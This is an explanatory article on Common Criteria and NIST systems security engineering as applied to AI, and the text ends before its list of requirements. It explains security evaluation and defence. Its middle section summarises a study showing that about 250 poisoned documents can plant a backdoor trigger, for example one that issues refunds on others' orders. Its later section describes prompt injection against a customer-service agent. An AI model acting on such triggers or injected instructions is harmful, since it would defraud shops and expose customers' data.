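# Systems security engineering and Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) in the development of AI systems

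## The basic ideas of systems security engineering and Common Criteria

Common Criteria is the usual name of ISO/IEC 15408, the international standard for evaluating the security of information technology products such as routers, smart cards and operating systems. A company states in writing what its product protects and against whom, provides evidence from the product's development, and pays an independent laboratory to check the claims against the evidence. A national certification body supervises the laboratory and issues the certificate. Much of the evidence comes from systems security engineering, the part of systems engineering that specifies, designs and verifies a system's security throughout its life.

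Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States developed Common Criteria in the 1990s. They wanted to replace several national sets of criteria, including the US Defense Department's Orange Book, with a single set so that manufacturers would not need a separate evaluation for each government they sold to. Agencies from twelve countries contributed to the 2022 version, according to the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022). It is a newer and still open question whether the method also suits AI systems, whose behaviour comes largely from training.

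### Claims, evidence and an independent check

An office that buys a router can check within an hour whether it forwards traffic, but not whether it would withstand a skilled attacker. The source code is usually secret, and few buyers could judge it if it weren't. A month of trouble-free use is weak evidence, because attackers look for inputs that ordinary use never produces. The buyer lacks assurance, which is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system meets its security claims. To provide assurance, someone must state the claims precisely enough that they could be shown to be false, and someone other than the seller must examine the evidence for them.

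*Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems*, Special Publication 800-160 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the engineering work of writing the claims and producing the evidence. It treats security as a property of the whole system. Engineers specify that property, weigh it against cost and performance, build it in and verify it, from the first requirements until the system's retirement. This work produces records that connect each claim to the reasons for believing it. Engineers can arrange those records as an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting.

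Newcomers easily confuse the three kinds of standard in this area. Engineering process standards, such as SP 800-160, set out the work that engineers should do at each stage of a system's life. Evaluation criteria set out what an evaluator must find in a product and its evidence to pass it. Management system standards apply to an organisation rather than a product. Under ISO/IEC 27001, an auditor checks whether a company identifies its information security risks, assigns responsibility for them and reviews its own controls. ISO/IEC 42001 has similar requirements for companies that develop or use AI. A company can hold both certificates and still sell a router with a serious flaw, because the auditor never examined the router.

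ISO/IEC 15408 provides criteria for evaluating a product, not instructions for building one. It still affects development, because some of the evidence needed for evaluation can exist only if the developer worked in a certain way. For example, developers cannot reliably reconstruct afterwards who changed which file and who approved the change, so they have to record this as they work.

### One evaluation, from profile to certificate

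Suppose a company makes a router for offices and wants to sell it to a government department.

It would first look for a protection profile, a reusable statement of security requirements for a category of products. Technical communities that include manufacturers, laboratories and government agencies write these profiles. The one for routers is the collaborative Protection Profile for Network Devices. According to *Common Criteria* by the Cyber Centre, the government agency that runs the Canadian programme, the programme endorsed version 4.0 in January 2026. The agency added a strong recommendation that devices not keep their local audit records entirely in volatile memory, where a power cut would erase them. The profile leaves that choice to the manufacturer, so two routers can both conform to it and still differ in whether any local audit records survive a power cut, which matters after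 a break-in.

Next the company writes a security target, which states its claims about this one product and is the document against which the laboratory will evaluate it. The document opens with the security problem. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), the current text of the standard's Part 1, is mainly about protecting assets from unauthorised disclosure or modification and from loss of use. The company lists the threats to these assets, such as an outsider intercepting an administrator's session. It also lists its assumptions, such as that the router will stand in a locked room, and any rules the buyer's organisation imposes. It then derives security objectives, some for the router and some for its surroundings. Each threat must have an objective that counters it, with a written justification. The locked room is an objective for the surroundings,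 so the buyer has to provide it.

The security target also defines the target of evaluation, which is the part of the product that the evaluation covers. Our company might include the router's hardware and operating system but leave out the cloud service through which customers manage it. This is allowed and often sensible, but the evaluation then doesn't cover attacks on the cloud service. The security functionality is the hardware, software and firmware within the target of evaluation that must work correctly for the security claims to hold.

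The company now states its requirements, drawing them from two catalogues. Functional requirements specify what the security functions must do, for example that the router must refuse an administrator without a valid password. Their catalogue, Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2026), includes reliable time stamps, the preservation of a secure state after a failure, and several forms of recovery, from manual to automated. Many entries have blanks to fill in or options to choose from, so the company can adapt them to its router. Assurance requirements, from Part 3, specify the evidence and checks needed to believe that the functions work. For example, the developer must supply test results for the login function, and the evaluator must repeat a sample of the tests.

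The company chooses and pays the laboratory that does the evaluation, a weakness that two controls are meant to offset. First, Canadian laboratories must be accredited to ISO 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, and meet further conditions that the Cyber Centre sets. Canada has two such laboratories. Second, the certification body oversees the technical work. The evaluators follow ISO/IEC 18045, the evaluation methodology, which lists the steps they must carry out for each assurance requirement. They first check that the security target is complete and consistent, since testing against a muddled claim proves little. They then study the design, test the router and try to break into it.

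How hard the evaluators must try depends on the attack potential that the router should withstand. Attack potential is a score for the effort an attack takes, based on the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it and equipment required. The scale runs from basic through enhanced-basic and moderate to high. If the evaluators find an attack that succeeds with less effort than the claimed level, the router fails that part of the evaluation. The company normally repairs it and tries again.

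Finally, the certification body reviews the laboratory's results and publishes a certification report and the certificate. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), member countries accept one another's certificates, so a single evaluation can serve several markets. This recognition covers only evaluations against internationally agreed profiles and those at the two lowest of the seven assurance levels, though some European countries recognise higher levels among themselves.

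### What the developer has to produce

Assurance requirements come in classes. Five of them account for most of the work on the product itself.

| Assurance class | What the developer produces |
|---|---|
| Development | Descriptions of the interfaces, the security architecture and the design; at higher levels also the source code or hardware design |
| Life-cycle support | Records of version control and delivery; at higher levels also of security at the development site and of the tools in use |
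| Guidance documents | Instructions for installing the product securely and for operating it |
| Tests | Test plans and results, with an account of which functions they cover |
| Vulnerability assessment | The product in a state fit for attack; the evaluator does the analysis, drawing on the other documents |

Life-cycle support is the class that covers the developer's own premises most extensively, and CCMB tightens its requirements in steps. At the lowest level, the developer only has to label the product and its parts uniquely. One level up, the developer needs a configuration management system, which records every version of every item. Higher levels add controls over who may make changes and protective measures at the development site, and then automation, tracking of known problems, and version control over the development tools. At the two highest levels, the developer must also justify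 that its site security is sufficient, rather than only list the measures.

### Seven assurance levels

Most companies use a ready-made package of assurance requirements, usually one of the seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs), rather than choosing requirements one at a time. Each level above the first includes all the requirements of the level below and adds new ones or makes existing ones stricter.

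| Level | Name | What it adds | Attacker to withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Independent tests against a specification; a short security target is enough | Publicly known weaknesses only |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Basic design, the developer's own test results, secure delivery | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller test coverage, controls at the development site | Basic |
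| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Modular design, source code for all the security functionality | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Design in a semi-formal notation, well-structured internals | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | A formal model of selected security policies, a layered and simple design | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Formal specification and high-level design; the evaluator repeats all the developer's tests | High |

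A semi-formal notation has fixed rules of form and meaning, like a well-defined diagram language. A formal one is mathematical and allows proofs.

In practice, the main division is between EAL4 and EAL5. CCMB expects an EAL1 evaluation to be possible without the developer's help, and regards EAL4 as the highest level to which a company could probably afford to upgrade an existing product line. It assumes that a product at EAL5 was probably designed for that level from the outset. From EAL5 upwards, the evaluation requirements shape the architecture, so evaluation cannot be left until the end of development. Fewer products are suited to these higher levels. CCMB describes EAL7 as currently practical only for products whose security functionality is tightly focused and open to extensive formal analysis.

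An evaluation assurance level measures how thoroughly evaluators examined the claims made about a product. It is commonly misread as a measure of how secure the product is, but the claims may be modest. A router with a short list of functions and generous assumptions about its surroundings can reach a higher level than a rival with stronger claims.

All seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs), including the highest, omit flaw remediation, the procedures by which a developer receives reports of flaws and issues repairs. Developers often add it voluntarily. The rules call this augmentation, and the plus sign in "EAL4+" marks it. Developers may add requirements to a level or replace its requirements with stronger ones, but they may not claim a level while leaving out any of its requirements.

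### Exact conformance to a protection profile

Two routers at EAL4 may have security targets so different that comparing their levels is of little use to a buyer. The alternative is exact conformance, in which the product's security target follows a protection profile and may not go beyond the scope that the profile allows. The company cannot drop a requirement, add extra claims or augment an assurance level. The profile usually comes with evaluation activities, specific instructions for checking each security function, so that two laboratories should reach the same verdict on the same router. The United States now accepts only evaluations against a profile.

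This approach makes products easier for buyers to compare, but manufacturers have less freedom to claim more than a profile requires, and evaluators who follow set instructions may look less hard for unexpected problems. It also requires someone to write a profile for each type of product. In March 2026 the Common Criteria Users Forum, an association of people who work with the standard, listed nine technical communities working on specifications. They covered networks, biometrics, databases, printers and similar subjects, but not AI. The forum's statement, CCUF (2026), mentions AI as a possible subject for a new community. A developer who wanted an AI product evaluated today could write its own security target and use an assurance level, or conform to a profile for ordinary software that leaves out most of what is specific to AI.

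### What a certificate means

A certificate confirms that evaluators checked one version of a product, in a stated configuration and to a stated depth, and found that it met the requirements in its security target. The Cyber Centre says its certificates are neither an endorsement nor a warranty, and advises buyers to consider other factors too, such as the vendor's reputation and country of origin. ISO/IEC warns that unsuitable methods, irrelevant security properties or inappropriate products can lead to "meaningless evaluation results". To judge a certificate's value, a buyer therefore has to read the security target, especially its boundary and assumptions.

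ISO/IEC 15408 excludes organisational and personnel measures that have no direct link to the product's security functions, although it acknowledges that they can contribute a great deal to security. It also excludes the mathematical strength of cryptographic algorithms, which national schemes may assess separately. The decision to put a product into operation is also outside the standard's scope. The evaluation is one input to that decision, and the people who make it have to consider the whole setting, including its non-technical parts.

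A certificate also covers a specific version of a product for a limited period. sec-certs' *Common Criteria*, a public register with nearly 7,000 records, lists a certificate for one Juniper network device that covers release 24.2R2 of its operating system and runs from June 2026 to June 2028. The certificate for a French smart-card application, issued on the same day, runs to 2031 and comes under EUCC, the European Union's cybersecurity certification scheme based on Common Criteria. Because a certificate is tied to a version, an owner may have to choose between certified software and repaired software. In July 2026 the Cyber Centre reported that a critical vulnerability affected a configuration of Cisco routers that it had certified. It advised users to move to a newer, repaired version, which it noted had no certificate.

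### The 2022 and 2026 editions

The current edition dates from spring 2026. ISO/IEC published Part 5, which contains the assurance levels, in April and Parts 1 and 3 in May. Part 2, Part 4 and the evaluation methodology also came out in May, according to *May 2026* (2026), a notice from the standards seller iTeh.

The previous revision, in 2022, was more substantial. It made exact conformance part of the standard and added two new parts: Part 4, a framework for writing evaluation methods, and Part 5, which contains the assurance levels formerly in Part 3. It also introduced multi-assurance evaluation, in which evaluators examine different parts of one product to different depths, and provided for the composition of assurance, so that a router maker can build on the evaluation results of an already certified chip in the router. Both ideas could matter for AI products, which typically combine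 a model with much conventional software.

By comparison, the 2026 edition makes minor changes. In Part 1, ISO/IEC lists revised terminology, a clearer rule for claiming conformance to packages, more accurate provisions for combining profile modules, and corrections of mistakes. In Part 3, which contains the evidence requirements for developers, ISO/IEC lists only revised terminology and the addition of a missing developer action for formal security models. None of the changes in these two lists concerns AI.

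The corrections were overdue, as CCMB's *CC Errata and Interpretation* (2024) already ran to 188 pages, and by March 2026 the list of errata had grown to 263. CCUF complained that its members had great difficulty applying the 2022 text alongside such a document and urged ISO/IEC to publish the new edition as soon as possible. Practice will change only gradually, however, because the recognition arrangement publishes its own version of the criteria. According to Common Criteria's *Publications*, that version was still the 2022 text with mandatory errata in March 2026. Under the arrangement's transition rules, security targets based on profiles from the previous generation remain acceptable until the end of 2027.

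### Learned behaviour and frequent change

Two properties of AI systems make these ideas hard to apply. The first is that much of their behaviour is learned. In a router, the rule that locks an account after five failed logins appears as a sentence in the security target, a module in the design and some lines of source code, and an evaluator can trace it from one to the next. A language model that refuses to help with a break-in contains no such lines. The model is a learned component, meaning a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules, and its refusal depends on a very large number of numerical parameters. Even if the developer hands over all of them, the evaluator cannot point to the place that implements the requirement.

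Tests also provide weaker evidence about an AI model. If the router rejects one wrong password, it will very probably reject the next, because the same code handles both, but a model may refuse a request in one wording and comply in another. A developer could limit its claims to the conventional software around the model, such as access control and logging, where the usual evidence is available, but the evaluation would then leave out the AI behaviour that worries people most.

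The other property is the pace of change. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, replace their models within months and often adjust them in between. Common Criteria allows changes to a certified product through a process called assurance continuity, in which the developer describes the changes and the certification body decides whether the certificate can stand or the product needs a new evaluation. This can be fairly quick for a router, since an engineer can show that a repair to the settings menu left the encryption module untouched. But further training can change any part of a model's behaviour, including parts the developer did not intend to change, and engineers cannot tell from a list of altered parameters which parts changed. The developer would have to repeat the security tests for each new version, and an evaluation commonly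 takes months.

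## NIST's engineering process applied to training a language model

The developer of a language model has to keep a list of the training documents as the work proceeds, just as a router's developer has to record the history of its files. Whether a model could pass an evaluation therefore depends partly on how its developer engineers the training pipeline, the programs and machines that turn collected text into a finished model.

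Volume 1 of NIST's SP 800-160 describes systems security engineering for all types of systems. NIST published the current revision in November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its advice is general, and an AI company has to work out how to apply it to AI. US government policy requires federal agencies to apply the publication to their high-value assets. Private companies can adopt as much of it as they find useful.

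### Losses first, causes second

*Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (Ross, Winstead and McEvilley, 2022) defines security as "freedom from the conditions that can cause a loss of assets with unacceptable consequences". An asset is anything of value, including things the system's owner has to protect for others. Engineers begin by asking which losses would be unacceptable, and they judge how bad a loss would be without considering its cause or probability. For example, a driver with a flat tyre can lose control of the car whether the tyre hit a nail or someone cut it. Engineers start with losses because a company can list what it has to lose, but nobody can list every attack in advance. They should then prepare for whatever can happen, even if it is unlikely.

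Such preparation could continue indefinitely, so Ross and colleagues add a stopping rule. A system is adequately secure if it reaches a minimum tolerable level and is also as secure as reasonably practicable. The second condition holds when any further improvement would require a disproportionate sacrifice of money, time or performance. They concede that this judgement is subjective and leave it to the stakeholders, the people and organisations with an interest in the system.

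NIST's process divides the work into three contexts. In the problem context, engineers and stakeholders set the security objectives, turn them into requirements and decide how to measure success. In the solution context, engineers design and build a system that meets the requirements, collecting evidence as they go. In the trustworthiness context, they organize the evidence into an assurance case and decide whether the system deserves trust. The three contexts form a loop, so engineers can return to the requirements and rewrite one if testing reveals a problem.

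Ross and colleagues also rank three grounds for confidence. Assertion is the weakest, and they count compliance with a standard as a form of it. Testing and analysis are stronger, although testing can find flaws without proving that none remain. Structured reasoning about how the parts combine, as in an assurance case, is the strongest, but it depends on expert judgement. They call security functions without matching evidence "veneer security" and consider them worse than useless, because owners rely on protection that may not exist.

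For the daily work, Ross and colleagues rely on ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, the international standard for system life cycle processes, which has thirty processes in four groups. Fourteen are technical and run from the first analysis of the business problem to the system's disposal. Eight cover managing technical work, such as configuration management, six concern the organisation as a whole, and two cover buying and selling. They give each process a security purpose, expected outcomes and tasks. In the first technical process, for example, engineers define the security side of the problem before anyone picks a type of solution. An AI company would ask at this point whether it needs to train a model at all. The processes have no prescribed order, so a company that works in short cycles can use them too.

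NIST's process separates verification, which checks whether a system meets its written requirements, from validation, which checks whether it meets the needs those requirements were supposed to express. A system can pass verification but fail validation if its requirements misstate those needs.

### Six design principles in a training pipeline

Ross and colleagues list thirty design principles, of which six have the most direct consequences for training.

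Under least privilege, each part of a system has only the access it needs to do its job. A program that strips advertisements from web pages needs to read raw pages and write cleaned ones, but it does not need access to the weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Such programs often depend on many open-source libraries, any of which an attacker might corrupt. If the company has applied least privilege, an attacker who takes over the program can spoil or steal some web text but cannot access the weights. Engineers also have less to analyse, because they can rule out whole categories of damage from that program.

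Mediated access means that a mechanism checks every use of a protected part against a set of rules. According to Ross and colleagues, without such checks there is no basis for claiming that a system is secure. The mechanism has to resist tampering, be impossible to bypass and be small enough to analyze thoroughly. Even one unofficial route undermines the claim of security. For example, if researchers connect directly to the store of weights to debug a run faster, they may do no harm, but the company can no longer say that its access log is complete.

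The principle of minimal trusted elements limits how many parts must work correctly for a system to be secure, because each one needs expensive engineering and analysis. This is particularly relevant to an AI company that might use a language model to decide which employee may open which file. The model would then become a trusted part, and nobody can analyse its billions of parameters as they would a short program. An ordinary access-control program can make the same decision from written rules.

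Some operations call for distributed privilege, in which several authorised people must act together. Publishing a model's weights is a good candidate, since a company cannot recall them once others have made copies. If two people must approve the release, an attacker would have to deceive or bribe both. Requiring two signatures causes delay, and staff will soon look for ways round the rule if it applies to routine work.

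Under the principle of substantiated trustworthiness, engineers should treat every part of a system as "guilty until proven innocent", including the parts they built themselves. In a training pipeline, these parts include downloaded text, purchased data, open-source code and any model that another developer trained. A company that builds on someone else's model usually has no record of the data used to train it. Ross and colleagues warn that reusing a component in a new setting may violate the assumptions that once justified trust in it.

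Compositional trustworthiness is the hardest of the six to apply to AI. Trustworthy parts may combine into an untrustworthy system, and a system may even be less trustworthy than its weakest part, so engineers have to judge it as a whole. For conventional systems, they make this manageable by dividing the design into modules with known dependencies. Training does not preserve such divisions because text from thousands of sources affects the same parameters. Even clean data and correct code do not prove that the resulting model will behave well.

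### A company trains a model

Suppose a company trains a language model for online shops. The model will answer customers' questions and, through connected software, look up and change their orders. The company first trains the model on 260 million documents collected from the web, a stage called pretraining. The documents average about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads text), or 260 billion tokens in total. The company then fine-tunes the model on 20,000 sample conversations that contractors wrote, tests it, and offers it as an online service without releasing the weights.

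The company lists its assets and what it could lose. Outsiders could plant text in the training data to teach the model something the company never intended. Someone could change the code to switch off a filter. A thief could copy the weights, which most of the company's spending went into producing, or an insider could replace them shortly before release. The test results are also an asset, and they could become unreliable if an employee under pressure changed a fail to a pass, or if test questions slipped into the training data and the model scored well because it had already seen the answers. The list also includes the customers' orders, although the company does not own them.

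From this list, the company selects three losses that it will not accept and writes a testable requirement against each.

The first requirement, a source cap, limits each outside source to 0.01 per cent of the pretraining text. The engineers assume that an outsider needs a substantial share of the text to steer the model. They write a program that identifies the owner of each website, counts the tokens from each owner and discards any tokens over the cap.

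The second is a two-person rule for the weights. No complete copy may leave the training machines unless two named managers approve. The engineers build a single gateway to the store of weights that requires both approvals and logs every request. They considered applying the rule to the partial copies that researchers make during a run, but found it would delay work many times a day. The assurance case should state openly that leaving these copies out is a judgement about what is reasonably practicable. The rule also depends on the security of the site, because the gateway is of little use if an intruder can steal the disks.

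The third requirement is that the service run only weights with a complete record of the data, code and test results behind them. A release program computes a cryptographic fingerprint of each item, a short number that changes if anyone alters the item, and signs the whole record. The service checks the signature and the fingerprints before it loads the weights. If a check fails, the service keeps running the previous version so that a fault in the release process does not take the shops offline.

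*Author's illustration: the trace from loss to evidence for an invented company*

| Unacceptable loss | Requirement | Design | Verification | Evidence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider steers the model through its training data | Source cap: no outside source supplies more than 0.01 per cent of the pretraining text | A program counts the text from each owner and discards the surplus | Engineers run the program on a test collection with oversized sources | A list of sources with their shares; the test report |
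| A thief obtains the weights | Two-person rule: no complete copy leaves without two approvals | A single gateway to the store of weights, with a log | Testers try to copy the weights with ordinary accounts, then with one manager's password | The network design; a report of the attempts; the access log |
| The shops receive a model that failed its tests or never took them | Release record: the service runs only weights with a complete, signed record | Fingerprints of data, code, weights and results, checked before loading | Testers try to load weights with one altered bit, then weights with a missing test result | A signed record for every version |

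An auditor can use the table to check what evidence there is that the company prevents a given loss, or which loss a given log file concerns. If nobody knows which loss a log file concerns, the company may be paying to keep a useless record. The trace also helps when the company retrains the model often. Programs automatically produce a new list of sources and release record for each version, while the evidence for the gateway remains valid until someone changes the gateway.

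All three requirements concern the pipeline, however. None of them says how the model must behave when a customer writes to it.

### Two hundred and fifty poisoned documents

In data poisoning, an attacker places documents in the training data to change what a model does. The aim is often a backdoor, meaning that the model behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as an unusual phrase, and then does what the attacker wanted. In our example, a customer who typed the phrase might receive a refund for an order someone else paid for.

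Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger data sets harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data sets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, giving larger models more text according to an established rule for matching data to model size. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size. In smaller experiments, they varied the ratio of poisoned to clean data and how the poisoned documents were spread through it. The number needed also stayed nearly constant when they poisoned the fine-tuning data.

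This result means the source cap would not prevent the attack. With 260 million documents, a limit of 0.01 per cent lets a single source contribute 26,000, about a hundred times what the attacker needs. Doubling the data would make the cap weaker, because each source could contribute twice as many documents while the attacker would need no more than before. A stricter cap would not solve the problem. If the company lowered the limit to 200 documents per source, it would lose most of the text from every large and useful website, and the attacker could get around the limit by registering a few more websites.

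The program did exactly what the engineers specified, and its test report is accurate. The program passed verification but failed validation because the problem context included the mistaken assumption that influence depends on share. Ross and colleagues anticipate this type of error when they warn against assurance claims that merely restate the requirements, since such claims presuppose that the requirements are correct.

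The two-person rule still protects the weights from theft when training data has been poisoned. The release record helps limit the damage, but it cannot reveal a backdoor, because the weights and test results are genuine and the tests did not include the trigger. Once somebody reports the trigger, the company can search the recorded data for it, find the poisoned documents, identify every version trained on them and retrain without them. Without the record, it would have to guess which of its older models were affected.

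The study has two limitations for our company. The largest commercial models have far more than 13 billion parameters, so applying the constant number to them is an extrapolation, though a worrying one. The figure of 250 also counts only documents that reach the training run. An attacker would have to publish more if the developer's filters removed some as duplicates or poor text, and how many more will vary by company. Even with these limitations, the source cap is still unsound, because the company has no other reason to believe that outsiders cannot plant a few hundred documents.

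So the engineers return to the problem context. The pretraining data is too large to inspect by hand, since one person reading a document a minute without sleep would need nearly 500 years. Two people could read the 20,000 fine-tuning conversations in about a month. Nobody should check conversations they wrote themselves, because one contractor could easily write 250.

For pretraining, the engineers stop trying to keep every poisoned document out and instead limit what a poisoned model can do. The new requirement is that software outside the model must refuse any change to an order that the customer could not make from her own account. This combines the principles of least privilege, mediated access and minimal trusted elements, and it now treats the model as untrusted. When the trigger appears, the model may request the refund, but the software refuses it. An evaluator can trace this rule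 from the requirement to a few lines of code, as with the router that locks an account after five failed logins.

A poisoned model could still give a customer false information about a product, and software that checks permissions would not detect this. The company can test for this and monitor the service, but it cannot show that no trigger exists. When a system cannot reach the necessary rigour, Ross and colleagues want the stakeholders to decide whether to accept the risk. In this case, the stakeholders would have to include the shops.

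### NIST's own guidance for AI developers

NIST has not issued a version of SP 800-160 for AI. Its work for AI developers builds on two other publications, a framework for secure software development and a catalogue of security controls.

NIST completed the first of these efforts in July 2024, when it released SP 800-218A, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Dual-use foundation models are, roughly, general-purpose models capable enough to pose serious security risks. The document adds AI practices and tasks to the Secure Software Development Framework, NIST's general recommendations for reducing vulnerabilities in software. Developers should use the two together. The document is for companies that train models, companies that build products on them and organisations that buy those products. It identifies the parts of a model's development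 that are critical for security and recommends ways to protect them.

The second effort has moved more slowly. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, which many organisations already apply to their computer systems. A control overlay adapts a selection of these controls to one technology or setting, filling in values the catalogue leaves open and adding guidance. In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays for five uses: generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and AI development itself. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* argues that the security of AI systems is closely tied to that of the infrastructure they run on, so organisations should extend the controls they already have.

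NIST had aimed to publish a first draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it released only an annotated outline, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, and invited comments until mid-February. The outline covers predictive AI, the kind that banks use to assess loans, but not language models. At the end of May 2026, NIST's list of publications for the project contained a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning but no overlay. The overlay for AI developers would connect the controls in SP 800-53 to the practices in SP 800-218A, but NIST said it would do that work only if resources allowed.

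Such controls would help our company with the two-person rule and the release record, which are close to what any careful software firm does. They are less likely to have preserved the source cap, because the engineers' error was a false belief about how models learn. In the ranking by Ross and colleagues, following a list of practices also gives an organisation only the weakest ground for confidence until it adds tests and its own argument.

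More recent NIST work addresses the environment in which models are trained. A draft on AI data centre security, SP 800-239, was open for comment until 25 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*. The draft contains a reference architecture and an analysis of threats and gaps. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that in October the three agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents bypass their operators' controls during training or evaluation.

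### Mature processes and flawed products

A customer who cannot inspect a pipeline might instead ask how well the company runs its security engineering. ISO/IEC 21827 provides a measure, the Systems Security Engineering Capability Maturity Model, which describes the characteristics an organisation's process needs for good security engineering. The standard dates from 2008, and ISO confirmed it unchanged in 2026. It covers the whole organisation and the whole life of a system, from development to decommissioning, and prescribes no particular process or sequence. As with ISO/IEC 27001, the assessor examines the company, not its products.

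Using such a rating assumes that mature processes lead to products with fewer flaws. ISO's summary of the standard gives no figures on this. It describes the model as a collection of practices "generally observed in industry", but common practices are not necessarily effective. To establish the link, researchers would have to compare the flaws in products from companies with different ratings, while allowing for the products' size and complexity and for how hard anyone had looked for flaws. Allowing for search effort is difficult because a mature company probably looks harder and so finds more flaws.

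Our invented company could earn a high rating and still ship a poisoned model. It wrote down its requirement, tested the program and kept the report, as an assessor would expect of a mature organisation. A company with a higher rating might have noticed the study and revised the requirement sooner, and a buyer could reasonably ask how long that takes.

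## A language-model product taken through a Common Criteria evaluation

The company that trained a model for online shops ended up treating the model as untrusted and checking its requests with ordinary software. The same design may let a company get a language-model product certified under today's rules, as long as none of the product's security claims depend on the model.

### Predictable output and the evidence for it

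The developer who describes a router's interface and the evaluator who repeats the developer's tests both rely on the same input producing the same output. A language model usually picks each word fragment at random, weighted by probability, so it may refuse a question once and reveal another customer's address when the question is repeated.

Seth Nielson, chief executive of Crimson Vista, addressed this problem in a talk for the International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC), held in Rome from 28 September to 1 October 2026. The abstract, ICCC's *Strategies for CC Compliance for Systems with LLMs* (2026), says that the whole standard rests on determinism, which makes the usual ways of evaluating design and tests "difficult, if not impossible, to apply" to language models.

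Randomness alone is a smaller obstacle than this suggests. A developer can set the model to choose the most probable fragment every time, which makes its answers largely repeatable. The standard also covers random number generators, whose output should be unpredictable. FCS_RNG.1, in Part 2 of Common Criteria (2022), requires their numbers to meet "a defined quality metric". An evaluator can test a long series of numbers against such a metric without having to predict any of them.

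The harder problem is that, even with the randomness switched off, a model's answer to one wording is poor evidence about its answer to another. In *SoK*, a study of failed and flawed evaluations, Patel (2026), a former evaluator at a US laboratory, describes the claims in a protection profile as lists, for example of cipher suites or key sizes, which the evaluator tests one entry at a time. Nobody can list a learned component's behaviour this way, and Patel considers it unclear what a functional requirement for such a component should specify.

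### Two routes to a certificate

Nielson's first route is to extend the standard. Experts would write supplemental functional packages, which are reusable sets of functional requirements, and protection profiles would include them to set limits on probabilistic outputs. A package might require an agent to refuse at least 99 per cent of the requests in a published collection of attacks. An evaluator could test this, but an attacker could keep searching for the remaining one per cent. If each new wording had an independent one per cent chance of success, an attacker who tried 500 would have a more than 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The package would therefore also need to specify how hard the evaluator must search.

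Taking a language-model product through a Common Criteria evaluation is a long-term proposal. ISO has projects to write functional requirements for AI, and the programme of the International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC) included a talk on an AI protection profile and a French proposal for evaluating products that contain AI.

The second route needs no change to the standard. The developer keeps the model out of the security functionality, isolates it, and places deterministic "mediator" components between it and the assets that need protection. The evaluator then examines the isolation and the mediators. Nielson proposes doing this at EAL2, the second-lowest assurance level and the highest that the recognition arrangement covers without an agreed profile.

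EAL2 also suits companies that build on someone else's model. Part 5 of Common Criteria (2022) recommends it where the complete development record is not readily available or access to the developer is limited. A company that licenses a model seldom has the training records, but at EAL2 it can still supply full evidence for the software it wrote. EAL2 should require no more effort than good commercial practice.

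### The agent and its boundary

Suppose a software company sells a customer-service agent that shops install on their own servers. The agent chats with customers, looks up their account records and issues refunds. The company licensed the agent's language model from another developer.

The model reads the conversation and composes requests, such as a refund of 50 dollars on order 1182. The mediator, a conventional program, checks each request against written rules and carries it out or rejects it. Only the mediator holds the passwords for the shop's database and payment service. The model runs in a sandbox, a closed environment from which it can reach only the mediator. The mediator takes the customer's identity from the login session and ignores any name in the model's request, because a manipulated model could supply any customer's name.

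The most familiar way to manipulate such a model is prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that the model treats as an instruction. A customer can type it into the chat or plant it in a delivery note that the model will read later. Poisoned training data could have the same effect. The company doesn't need to predict the method, because it designs the mediator assuming that the model may send any request.

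The target of evaluation consists of the mediator, the sandbox, the log and the model. The first three form the security functionality. The shop's login service, database and payment service are outside the target, so the company has to state what it assumes about them. Patel warns that each such delegation can be reasonable by itself, but enough of them "hollow the evaluation out". The login is the most serious one here, because an attacker who logs in with a stolen password will get the victim's records, and no requirement on the mediator will prevent it.

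The company could also have left the model outside the target of evaluation. A shop could then replace the model and still run the certified version of the product. With the model inside, every new model makes a new version, and the company has to ask the certification body to extend the certificate. The company would have a good argument for the extension, since none of its claims relies on the model, but the certification body decides. One reason to keep the model inside is that a buyer would probably expect the certificate for an AI agent to identify the model that the evaluators received.

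*Author's illustration: threats and objectives for an invented customer-service agent*

| Threat | Objective for the product | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker uses the model to read another customer's record | The mediator releases a record only in a session of the customer who owns it | FIA_UID.2, FDP_ACC.2, FDP_ACF.1, FMT_MSA.3 |
| An attacker uses the model to obtain a refund on another customer's order, or one of more than 50 dollars | The mediator pays refunds only on the customer's own orders and only up to 50 dollars each | FDP_ACC.2, FDP_ACF.1 |
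| A manipulated model acts on the database or payment service without a check | The mediator checks every operation that the model requests | FDP_ACC.2 |
| An attack leaves no trace | The mediator records every request, including those it refuses | FAU_GEN.1 |

The shop must meet two objectives. Its login service must identify customers correctly, and its database and payment service must accept the agent's requests only from the mediator.

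### Five functional requirements

In the standard's notation, the first letter of a requirement's code shows whether it is a functional (F) or an assurance (A) requirement. The next two letters give the class, such as DP for the protection of user data, and the last three give the family within that class. Square brackets mark the blanks the company has filled in. TSF refers to the security functionality, and SFP to a policy that it enforces. The company calls its policy the Customer Data Policy.

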